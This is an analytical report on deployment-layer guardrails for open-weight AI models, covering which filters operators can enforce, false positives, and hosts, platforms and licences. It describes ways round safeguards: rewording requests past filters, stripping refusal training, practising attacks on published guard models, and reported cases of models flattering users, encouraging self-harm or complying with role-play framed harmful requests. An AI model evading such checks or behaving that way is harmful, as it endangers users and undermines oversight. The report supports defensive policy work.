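# Deployment-layer guardrails for open-weight AI models: what they can enforce, how often they block harmless requests, and how model cards should report them

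## Guardrails, weights and who runs the model

A deployment-layer guardrail is a safeguard outside an AI model, such as a filter on what users type or what the model answers, a log that staff review, or a rule about who may open an account. Companies that offer chatbots over the internet usually run several of these at once. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but the download does not include the company's logs, account rules or running filters. A chatbot and the model inside it can therefore differ considerably in safety, even when they share a name.

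Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company released for download, the larger with 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller with 20.9 billion. The smaller one is 12.8 GiB and runs on a machine with as little as 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. The larger one needs a single 80 GB data-centre graphics processor.

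Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from models nobody outside the company can use, through chatbot apps and programming interfaces (APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to the model), to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Open-weight models are near the open end. Anyone who has the weights can study, change and share them, and can run them on a private or rented computer. The developer cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from one website at over 3 million a month.

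An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because the usual definition of open source also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met that requirement. It also estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so this estimate deserves some caution, although the report cites a similar figure from the research group Epoch AI. Companies are still releasing open-weight models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

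### One request through a hosted chatbot

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The question is harmless, and the answer might keep a person out of hospital. But the question shares most of its words with a request for instructions on making a toxic gas. It is a benign look-alike, meaning a harmless request worded like a harmful one.

The service first checks the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages list identity verification, age assurance and a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work. An account's history can also change what the user gets. For the Astra model, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes refusals across a broader range of cybersecurity requests for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. These controls depend on the company's servers and customer records. They don't apply to a person who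 downloads a model, because that person has no account with the developer.

Next the service places a system prompt in front of the question. This text, usually hidden from the user, tells the model what role to play and what to avoid. It is outside the weights, but the model's tendency to follow it comes from training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over messages from an app's developer, and developer messages over messages from the user. Someone who downloads gpt-oss gets that training, but writes the system prompt themselves or leaves it empty. The models also follow this ranking imperfectly. In OpenAI's tests, both gpt-oss models generally did worse than OpenAI's o4-mini when messages conflicted, so a company that relies on the system prompt as a safeguard may get less protection than OpenAI gets with o4-mini.

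The question then goes through an input filter, a separate program (a classifier) that estimates whether a request breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several such classifiers running at once, each detecting one type of harm. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious code, the service can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. The filter is not part of the weights, so people who download the model get one only if the developer publishes it too, and they still have to install it and connect it to the model.

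The question then reaches the model, where the safeguard is in the weights. If training has gone well, the model explains that bleach and ammonia should not be mixed, and it would decline to help someone who wanted to gas a neighbour. This is the only step that people who download the model receive in full.

An output filter examines the text as the model writes it. An answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built what they call an exchange classifier. It scores the question first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens, together with the question, so that the service can cut off an answer halfway. Their team at Anthropic also built filters called linear probes. These take as input the numbers that the model computes internally while it answers, but they have their own small set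 of parameters, and software around the model has to act on their scores. Someone who downloaded the weights of a model guarded this way would not receive the probes unless the developer had published them too.

Finally, the service keeps a record. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for patterns that no single conversation would reveal, such as an influence campaign spread over many harmless-looking requests. Staff can then warn the user or close the account. When people run downloaded weights themselves, the developer has no record to examine. According to OpenAI's help page for gpt-oss, the company does not receive data that people send to self-hosted copies unless they share it or use one of its managed hosting partners.

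The UK AI Security Institute makes the same distinction in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calling safeguards built into the model "model-based" and external ones "scaffolding-based". It notes that users can trivially disable the external ones, but says these still protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into products.

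### Guard models and refusal training

Many input and output filters are guard models, which are classifiers separate from the main model that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Building a guard model starts with a written policy. For the cleaning question, the policy might permit safety advice about household chemicals and prohibit instructions for producing toxic gases.

There are two common ways to turn the policy into a working filter. In the traditional one, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people label thousands of examples according to the policy, and a classifier learns to separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. The classifier is never given the policy text, so changing the policy means retraining. The other way is to give a model the policy each time, along with the text to be judged. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guard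 models, works this way and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. An operator can then rewrite the policy and apply the new version at once. This method takes more time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A traditional classifier typically produces a score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which the filter blocks a request. In a made-up example on a scale from 0 to 1, an open request for toxic gas instructions scores 0.9, the cleaning question scores 0.35, and a disguised version of the toxic gas request scores 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks only the open request. With the threshold at 0.25, it blocks all three.

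At a threshold of 0.5, the disguised request gets through, which is a miss. At 0.25, the person with the cleaning products gets no answer, which is a false positive. No threshold gets all three cases right, because the harmless question scores higher than the disguised harmful one, and only a better classifier would change that. A false positive leaves the user without an answer, while a miss may harm somebody who never used the chatbot. OpenAI expected false positives from the safeguards around Astra and warned in its announcement that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

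Whether an operator should tolerate more false alarms or more misses depends on what happens after the filter flags something. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system with two classifiers in sequence. They set the first, which uses little compute, to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal testing, and it sent about 10% of all traffic to the second. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one caused a refusal, but here a flag only led to a closer check. For the second classifier, which could block, they chose the threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

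Refusal training is a different kind of safeguard. It changes the main model's weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. The principal method, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, has people rate a model's outputs and then trains the model to produce outputs of the kind they rated well. OpenAI used a further technique on gpt-oss, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. (Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. That limits what a model knows, whereas refusal training affects what it is willing to do with its knowledge.)

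A block by a guard model and a refusal by the main model can look identical to the user, since either may produce a polite message about being unable to help. If someone removes the guard model, a request it used to block reaches the main model, which may or may not decline it. Refusal training remains in every unmodified copy of the main model, though people can weaken it by tampering with the weights or the model's internal states. Guard models are also much easier to adjust. An operator can change a threshold in an afternoon, while changing what the main model refuses generally takes more training.

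### Who runs the model

With a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT, one company trains the model, runs it and maintains the filters. With an open-weight model, several parties divide this work.

The developer trains the model and decides whether to publish it. A download platform, such as Hugging Face, stores and distributes the files. A hosting service, which OpenAI calls an inference provider, runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Some companies build products on the model, such as a homework helper for schools, and private users run it on their computers at home. One organisation can have more than one role. For example, Hugging Face distributes gpt-oss and also offers to run it. OpenAI developed gpt-oss but does not offer it in ChatGPT or through its API.

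Guardrails depend most on the operator, meaning whoever runs a copy of the model and decides what software surrounds it. The operator may be the developer, a hosting service, the homework company or the person at home.

Responsibility can be shared even when a single developer runs a closed model. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* tells companies that build on its API that they are responsible for safeguards on their own deployments, while Anthropic monitors API use and acts on violations. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that these companies could also require customers to register, limit them to a fixed set of prompts, or suspend repeat offenders. If the homework company rents an open-weight model from a hosting service, the host takes Anthropic's place and can monitor traffic in much the same way, if it chooses to. If the company runs the weights on its own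 servers, no second party monitors their use. A private user running the model on a laptop is both the operator and the only customer, so a filter runs only as long as that person wants it.

### Two kinds of safety claim

OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety. The company added that some of them would need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

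A weight-level claim is about the downloadable model with nothing around it:

> As downloaded, gpt-oss-120b does not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber capability.

OpenAI does make this claim, and if it is true, it applies to every unmodified copy, whoever runs it. The company also fine-tuned copies of the model for harmful use, as an attacker with strong technical resources might, and reported that these stayed below the threshold too.

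A deployment-level claim is about the model together with named guardrails that a named operator keeps running. The host and the numbers in this one are invented:

Northgate Hosting's service uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to screen every request and answer under the company's March policy. In a test of 100 harmful requests on this service, gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful answer to 97.

The evidence for such a claim can be just as good. But the claim no longer applies once Northgate rewrites its policy or switches off the guard model, and it never covered a copy of the model on someone's laptop.

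Published refusal rates do not always come with a note on whether guardrails were on during testing. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article in the Russian outlet ixbt.com. Mistral also warns, according to the same article, that the guardrails on its API do not automatically carry over to self-hosted copies. If those guardrails were off during the tests, the 96.6% describes the weights, and a company that downloads Large 4 can expect about the same rate from an unmodified copy on the same tests. If they were on, the figure describes Mistral's own service, and the downloaded model may refuse less.

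## What a filter can enforce when anyone can run the model

Mistral cannot keep its API guardrails in place when other people run Large 4 on their own servers, and the same is true of any developer that publishes weights. However good a filter is, it stays in force only where someone can keep it running, which depends on who is imposing it and on whom.

A party can enforce a safeguard if it can keep the safeguard in place when a user wants to remove it. Whether a safeguard is enforceable therefore depends on who imposes it and on whom. A hosting service can enforce a filter on its customers, but the model's developer cannot enforce that filter on the hosting service, which runs its own copy of the model and can remove the filter.

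A filter can be enforceable without being effective. A host might run a filter that no customer can switch off but that misses 40% of harmful requests. A customer who rewords a request until it gets through has evaded the filter, but the filter is still running, and the host can improve it or close the account. Neither measure stops someone who runs the model without the filter.

### Why the developer cannot impose a filter on everyone

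The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A filter acts only on requests and answers that pass through it.
2. The operator decides what passes through it.
3. When the weights are public, anyone can become an operator.
4. Therefore the developer cannot impose the filter on everyone who uses the model.

The first premise holds because the main model can answer whether or not a guard model is running. The second is about who controls the software. A licence or law may give an operator a strong reason to run a filter, but the operator still has to switch it on.

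The third premise is the most open to dispute. Becoming an operator takes hardware and some skill, and the largest models take a lot of both. Engineers may also find a way to publish weights that do not run without permission. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on encrypting a model's parameters and managing the keys on the graphics processor, so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. The paper adds that nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model. If it worked, somebody would again hold a key, and the release would be less open than usual.

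A developer that releases a model's weights can still filter traffic on its own servers, as can any other operator. But it can no longer apply a filter to all users or withdraw a version from all of them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model.

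### One request, four operators

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists three ways to get it: through Tinker, the company's own fine-tuning service; through other companies that host it; and as a download from Hugging Face. The operator may therefore be Thinking Machines Lab, another hosting company, a business running a downloaded copy on its server, or an individual running one on a private machine.

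Suppose that a fraudster sends the same request to all four: "For my crime drama, write the text message in which the con man poses as a bank and asks for a card number." Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling occasionally complies with role-play and indirectly framed prompts about harmful topics, so assume that it would comply with this one. Assume too that a guard model would recognise the trick. (It would also block a real screenwriter who typed the same words, which would be a false positive.)

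| Operator | Who can switch the filter on or off | Who can observe use | Who can install a patch | Who can revoke the fraudster's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, through its own endpoint | The developer | The developer | The developer, for all its customers at once | The developer |
| A third-party host | The host | The host | The host | The host, on its own service only |
| A business with its own server | The business | The business | The business | The business |
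| The fraudster, on a private machine | The fraudster | The fraudster | The fraudster | Nobody |

On Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab can put a guard model in front of Inkling that a fraudster cannot remove. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says hosted access carries less risk than releasing weights partly because the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. But the company has less control than it would over an ordinary chatbot, because Tinker customers can train the model on their own data. It accepts that this permits more misuse than an API that only answers questions. Several of the tampering studies cited by Casper and colleagues used fine-tuning services of this type. Keeping the weights private therefore lets the provider keep its filter running, but does not fully protect the model's refusal training.

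The fraudster is in a similar position at a third-party host if the host runs a filter. Thinking Machines Lab encourages operators to screen requests and answers, especially in consumer products, and names Llama Guard, a family of guard models, as compatible with Inkling. But hosts can ignore this advice, and a fraudster cut off by one host can try others until they find one that runs no filter. The developer may never learn of this, because the requests go to the host.

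If a furniture shop runs Inkling on its own server as a customer-service chatbot and the fraudster is a customer, the shop can enforce a filter on customers just as a host can. No outsider can enforce a filter on the shop without legal or contractual power over it. If Thinking Machines Lab published an improved version, the shop would benefit only after installing it, and Tse and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that downstream developers will adopt a fix. If the fraudster is the shop's system administrator, they can switch the filter off, so the shop can enforce it against them only if it has limited who may change the settings.

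The fraudster could install Llama Guard on the private machine, but could also delete it at any time. A developer that regretted the release could remove the files from the download page or try to make the model obsolete by publishing a safer replacement, but neither step would affect the fraudster's copy. The UK AI Security Institute thinks removing the files can still slow a model's spread.

### Does expensive hardware keep people on hosted services?

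Almost nobody can run Inkling at home, although everything above assumes that the fraudster can. For normal use, a model's weights have to fit into the memory of one or more graphics processors. Inkling's 975 billion parameters take two bytes each in the full-size format, or 1.95 TB in total, and Thinking Machines Lab specifies at least 2 TB of graphics memory. That takes eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or sixteen of its H200s. A compressed version stores most parameters in about half a byte each and needs at least 600 GB, which four B300s or eight H200s can provide.

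Inkling uses only 41 billion of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may use different parameters. Even the compressed version needs more than 37 times the memory of a 16 GB laptop.

Perhaps most people will use open-weight models through a host, which can filter. Tse and colleagues partly accept this objection. They expect the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

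Hosting is a large business. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* repeats claims from two hosts. Together AI says its traffic grew from roughly 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months, and Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day. These figures are self-reported, and without a comparable figure for self-hosted use, they don't show what share of use is hosted. The article hypothesizes that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running the models themselves.

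Surveys offer some support for this but do not settle it. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Users of open models often complained about deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, which a host would handle, but the results do not separate hosted from self-hosted users. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that Mozilla's study of open models also drew on 100 trillion tokens of traffic from OpenRouter. OpenRouter passes requests on to hosts, so its data exclude models that people run privately.

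Private use is hard to filter or count because the requests do not pass through any company that could block or log them. Internet scans detect a little of it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. These machines operated outside the guardrails and monitoring that platforms provide by default. Nearly half could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. The scans lasted 293 days, and a core of about 23,000 machines produced most of the activity, so 175,000 is not the number running at any one time. But the count leaves out every machine that is not publicly reachable.

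Nobody can say with much confidence what fraction of open-weight use is hosted. If it were 95%, for example, filters at the hosts could prevent a large part of the accidental harm. They would do less to stop fraudsters, because people who intend harm have a good reason to run the model themselves if every host refuses them.

That person doesn't have to run Inkling, either. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop. According to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026), Thinking Machines Lab also has a smaller model, Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the parameters would take up about 138 GB, which could just fit on two 80 GB processors. Smaller models are usually less capable, which hardly matters to a fraudster who wants a convincing text message but may matter a great deal to someone whose crime involves a difficult scientific problem.

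Nobody has to buy the processors, because cloud companies rent out single servers that hold eight H200s. The renter chooses the software and is therefore the operator. A cloud company can ask for identification and end the rental, but if it supplies only the machine, it does not ordinarily read what the renter types into a model. The hardware requirements are a good reason to expect fewer people to run the largest models without a filter, but they do not give the developer a way to impose one on those who do.

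### Why the critics of filters still recommend them

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. They started from an earlier framework that assumes the developer controls deployment, and worked out which of its measures would still work after the weights were released. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on know-your-customer checks (verifying who users are), restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model. All three require the developer to control the interface between the user and the model, and the developer loses that control once the weights are public.

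This changes how Tse and colleagues would decide whether to release a model. A company might reasonably offer a model with a dangerous ability through an API, because filters and account checks reduce the risk. If the company published the weights, Tse and colleagues would judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and would treat it as crossing the danger threshold at a lower level of capability. For intermediate risks, they recommend restricted or staged release. They report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

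Filters are useful in a staged release because the developer controls who can run the model until it publishes the weights. During that time, the developer can watch how people try to misuse the filtered model, and delay publication if the results are bad. Thinking Machines Lab favours staged release for its own future models, but notes that each expansion of access gives more people the chance to misuse the model as well as giving defenders more to learn from.

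Tse and colleagues still recommend guard models after a model is published, though they say anyone with the weights can trivially disable these guards. They adopt the UK AI Security Institute's three reasons: accidents, unsophisticated users and the needs of other developers. These reasons depend to different degrees on whether the guards can be enforced.

A filter can prevent accidents even if the person running the model is able to remove it. A teacher who runs a homework helper for ten-year-olds, for example, wants the filter to work and has no reason to remove it. The teacher needs an accurate filter that is easy to install.

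Downstream developers can still enforce a filter on their own users. A furniture shop, for example, cannot train its own guard model, but if it can download one, it can apply that filter to every customer. Without a free guard model, such a business may have no filter at all.

The argument that filters deter unsophisticated users is weaker. Someone who downloads only the weights has no filter to disable, so a filter deters these users only if the software they use to run the model includes one by default. Tse and colleagues observe elsewhere in the framework that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run without knowing how it was done. A filter may therefore stop fewer beginners a year after release than it did in the first month.

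Casper and colleagues leave filters out of their list of 16 open technical problems because the list covers only safeguards that apply to open-weight releases and that users cannot trivially disable. Output filters fail the second condition. The list is limited to what to research, and they still call filters potentially very valuable to release alongside a model and stress that the strategies they leave out may be crucial. The UK AI Security Institute includes filters in its toolkit but singles out two other measures as among the most important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and auditing with full access to the model.

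These three groups agree on the facts, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Four of Casper's co-authors list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, Casper commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues, and that framework cites the institute's post in its case for guard models. Their case for filters on self-hosted models also rests on reasoning, since none of them measures how many accidents such a filter prevents or how many beginners it turns away. The reasoning about accidents and downstream developers seems sound to the extent that operators install the filters.

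Tse and colleagues also write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once a developer has released the weights. This is nearly right from the developer's position, though people can undo that training too. But a host's filter still applies to the host's customers, and in the same framework they call distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining places for customer checks and monitoring.

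### Should developers publish the guard model too?

OpenAI supplies downstream developers with a filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, whose main attraction is that operators write their own policies. OpenAI's example is a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating, which no general-purpose safety filter would cover. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The homework company could start from one of these and edit it.

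OpenAI's published safeguard models are not much less accurate than the tool it uses internally. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model judged each text under several policies at once and was counted correct only if it got every policy right. OpenAI's internal tool was correct on 52.2% of texts, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on 46.3% and the smaller one on 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training, was correct on 32.5%. The test is deliberately severe, and these figures don't measure the share of harmful requests that a filter would catch. They suggest that an operator who writes several policies should check the model's verdicts before relying on them.

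Running the filter also takes memory and computing power. OpenAI says the larger guard model fits on a single 80 GB processor, as gpt-oss-120b does, so an operator who wants both loaded at once needs about twice the memory. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning. A company with a reputation to protect may think this worthwhile, but a host that competes on price has a reason to skip the filter. OpenAI leaves developers to decide how, "if at all," to use the guard model's conclusions.

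OpenAI cannot ensure that people use the guard model as a guard model. It recommends against using the model as a chatbot, but tested how it would behave as one because anyone can download it. In OpenAI's harder tests of conversations about disallowed content, the larger guard model did somewhat worse than gpt-oss-120b in most categories and better in a couple. For example, 79.2% of its answers to requests about violent crime were not unsafe, compared with 81.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

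Publishing a guard model also lets outside researchers look for requests that it wrongly blocks, or for languages in which it works badly, without asking its developer for access. ROOST, which builds open safety tools and helped OpenAI prepare the release, argues that organisations should be free to study and modify critical safety technology.

Attackers can examine the published classifier too. In *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, Nolan (2025) quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, who expects publication to make it easier to develop ways around this classifier and similar safeguards. An attacker with a copy can automatically try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets through. Some prompts found this way on open models also work on closed ones.

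OpenAI's own tests give some indirect reason for concern that hostile text could override a filter's policy. The company recommends putting the policy in the developer's message and the text to be judged in the user's message. In a related test, it forbade a certain phrase in the developer's message, then tried to trick the model into producing it through the user's message. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 0.909 and the larger guard model 0.789, where 1 is best. But the test measured whether the model withheld a phrase, not whether it judged a harmful request correctly, so it doesn't show how often hostile text would fool the filter.

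Two other researchers whom Nolan interviewed thought publication worthwhile. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expects problems in the short term but stronger defences later, because more people will find and repair the weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway. Without looking for one, his group had recently found a method that bypassed the safeguards of all the major developers about 95% of the time. He thinks developers may as well have a tool that works against less determined people.

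Trager's argument is persuasive for a homework app whose alternative is no filter, but less so for a host that relies on the same guard model to stop serious criminals. If an attacker can practise only on the host's service, every failed attempt leaves a record, and the host may close the account before the attacker finds a prompt that works. With a private copy of the guard model, the attacker can make those failed attempts where the host cannot see them. The host still has its logs and account controls, which the attacker cannot download, and it can make private practice less useful by keeping its written policy secret or adding a second, unpublished filter.

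## Hosts, platforms, licences and laws that can still require a filter

A host can run a filter on its own servers whether or not its customers agree, while a licence or a law can only require someone else to run one. That requirement can formally cover people whom no technical measure reaches, even a fraudster running the model on a private machine. But it helps only if they comply, or if someone discovers the violation and can act on it.

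| Party | What it can require | Whom that reaches | How it would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | A filter on every request, identity checks | Its own customers | Its logs |
| Download platform | Rules for uploads, conditions for downloads | People who use the platform | Its own searches, reports from outsiders |
| Licensor, usually the developer | Limits on use, or a filter | People and companies bound by the licence | Public products and model pages |
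| Government | Tests, documents, incident reports, possibly a filter | Companies within its jurisdiction | Inspections, incident reports, complaints |

### GLM-5.3's two weeks behind an API

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company at first offered the model only through its coding products and API, and promised the weights in roughly two weeks, after more safety evaluation and hardening. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that Z.AI held them back because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding such flaws, up from 77.2 for its predecessor, and 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them, up from 24.4.

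For the two weeks before the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, Z.AI had the same control over requests and accounts as the provider of a closed chatbot. After that, a filter on Z.AI's API could cover only the people who chose to use that API. The official download page for *GLM-5.3* lists hosted services but also gives commands for running the model on one's own server.

The delay was still useful because Z.AI could change the weights before anyone could download them. It may also have helped defenders a little, though two weeks is not long to fix the 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.AI said its systems had found in 269 open-source projects. At launch, 53 of these were public, and Z.AI was still notifying the affected projects about the others.

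*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in September. GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and in a separate set of tests, a copy without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. In early October, about six weeks after the weights came out, Hugging Face took down a modified copy whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use.

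### Hosting services

A host can decide whether its customers may turn off a filter. Suppose Northgate Hosting, the invented company from earlier, offers GLM-5.3. It could screen every request with a guard model that customers cannot disable, or it could turn the guard model on by default and let customers disable it. The second option mainly protects customers who never change the settings, and their users.

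Northgate could instead sell a version that doesn't refuse and let customers choose their own moderation. A crime novelist might prefer this service because neither the model nor a filter would block a murder scene. The homework company would have to add its own filter, which the fraudster would not do. All three services could advertise the same model under the same name, so a customer who needs a filter has to ask what the host runs by default and who can change it.

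Hosts that can run a filter do not always use it. Hugging Face hosts small web apps called Spaces, many of which let people use an open image model through a simple page. AI Forensics examined the most widely used Spaces and created some of its own for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of moderation. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

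Of the requests that AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. That is about 61% of all the monitored requests. These requests went to image tools, and chatbot hosts may well filter more. Hugging Face could have required a filter on the image apps it hosted, but most of them had none.

AI Forensics could discover this because anyone can send a prompt to a public Space and see the response. Outsiders can test a host's filter the same way without the host's permission, but they see only how it handles their own prompts.

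### Hugging Face's rules for uploads

As a download platform, Hugging Face has less control. It can refuse to distribute a file, but it does not run the copies people have already downloaded.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, as Stokel-Walker reports. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside analysis, people must also take steps to reduce the risk before they upload something that others could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders who disagree can complain by email. The company also reserves the right to act on content outside the listed categories, which ConductAtlas suggests lets it respond to new risks.

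The word "designed" in the policy is hard to interpret, because removing a model's refusals makes it more useful to criminals but doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for crime. One developer of software that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is simply an "answering machine". A security team testing its own company's network might also want such a model.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is roughly 0.2% of the more than three million models that Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* says the platform hosts. The count leaves out models whose uploaders don't use such tags.

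The GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October was an easier case, because it was named for a purpose that the policy prohibits. Qazinform reported that the company removed it for breaking the content policy, and that no evidence connected the decision to Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face. But in November, Stokel-Walker found other models on the platform that were openly marketed for offensive cyber use. One model's creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

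Outsiders have often been the ones to notice breaches. In July 2025 the same publication sent Hugging Face links to models for making deepfake pornography of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company then removed some of the models but not all, and did not ban the prolific uploaders the article mentioned. A platform with three million models could hardly inspect each one by hand, but it could search for names and tags that advertise a prohibited use, which is roughly what the journalists did.

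Removing stripped models from a platform seems worthwhile even if determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is different from distributing ready-made versions to everyone. That seems right, and a platform that applied its policy consistently would make such models harder for beginners to find.

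The prospect of removal can also encourage copying. Qazinform describes tech bloggers who urged their readers to save open models, GLM-5.3 among them, in case Hugging Face shut down or restricted access. (The company's chief executive replied that it wasn't going anywhere.)

### Licences

A licence can apply to a model on any server, including those that neither the developer nor Hugging Face controls. Licences vary widely in what they require.

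OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the files for any purpose if they keep certain notices. An operator that runs gpt-oss without a filter does not breach the licence. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a government that runs gpt-oss on a classified network with no outside connection. The government needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate.

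A developer can combine Apache 2.0 with a separate policy. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes open models whose weights are under Apache 2.0, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy on Hugging Face before downloading them, and the site records their acceptance. The record does not cover what users do afterwards, and Apache 2.0 allows them to pass the files to someone who never saw the policy. Uploaders of models with their safeguards removed use similar gates. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative of this kind whose files were available only to users who accepted certain conditions.

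Other licences, such as Meta's Llama Community License and the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), contain the restrictions themselves. These typically concern what people do with the model. A ban on producing malware, for example, applies whether or not the operator runs a filter. A furniture shop could comply without a filter, as long as the shop itself did nothing prohibited.

A developer could also add a licence clause about guardrails, such as one that ends the rights of anyone who disables a safeguard without installing a suitable replacement. If the clause covered only safeguards contained in the model, it might not apply to a separate guard model. It also would not apply to an operator that had never installed a guard model, since that operator would not have disabled anything. A developer that wants operators to run a filter would do better to require one explicitly and state what it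 must block.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which includes a term aimed at hosts. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) reports that certain companies selling access to the model must undergo a security review by Z.AI if their combined revenue exceeds a set threshold. This gives Z.AI some influence over businesses whose servers it cannot control. Large hosts advertise, so a breach would be fairly easy to notice, and they have a good deal to lose. The requirement does not cover smaller hosts or private users.

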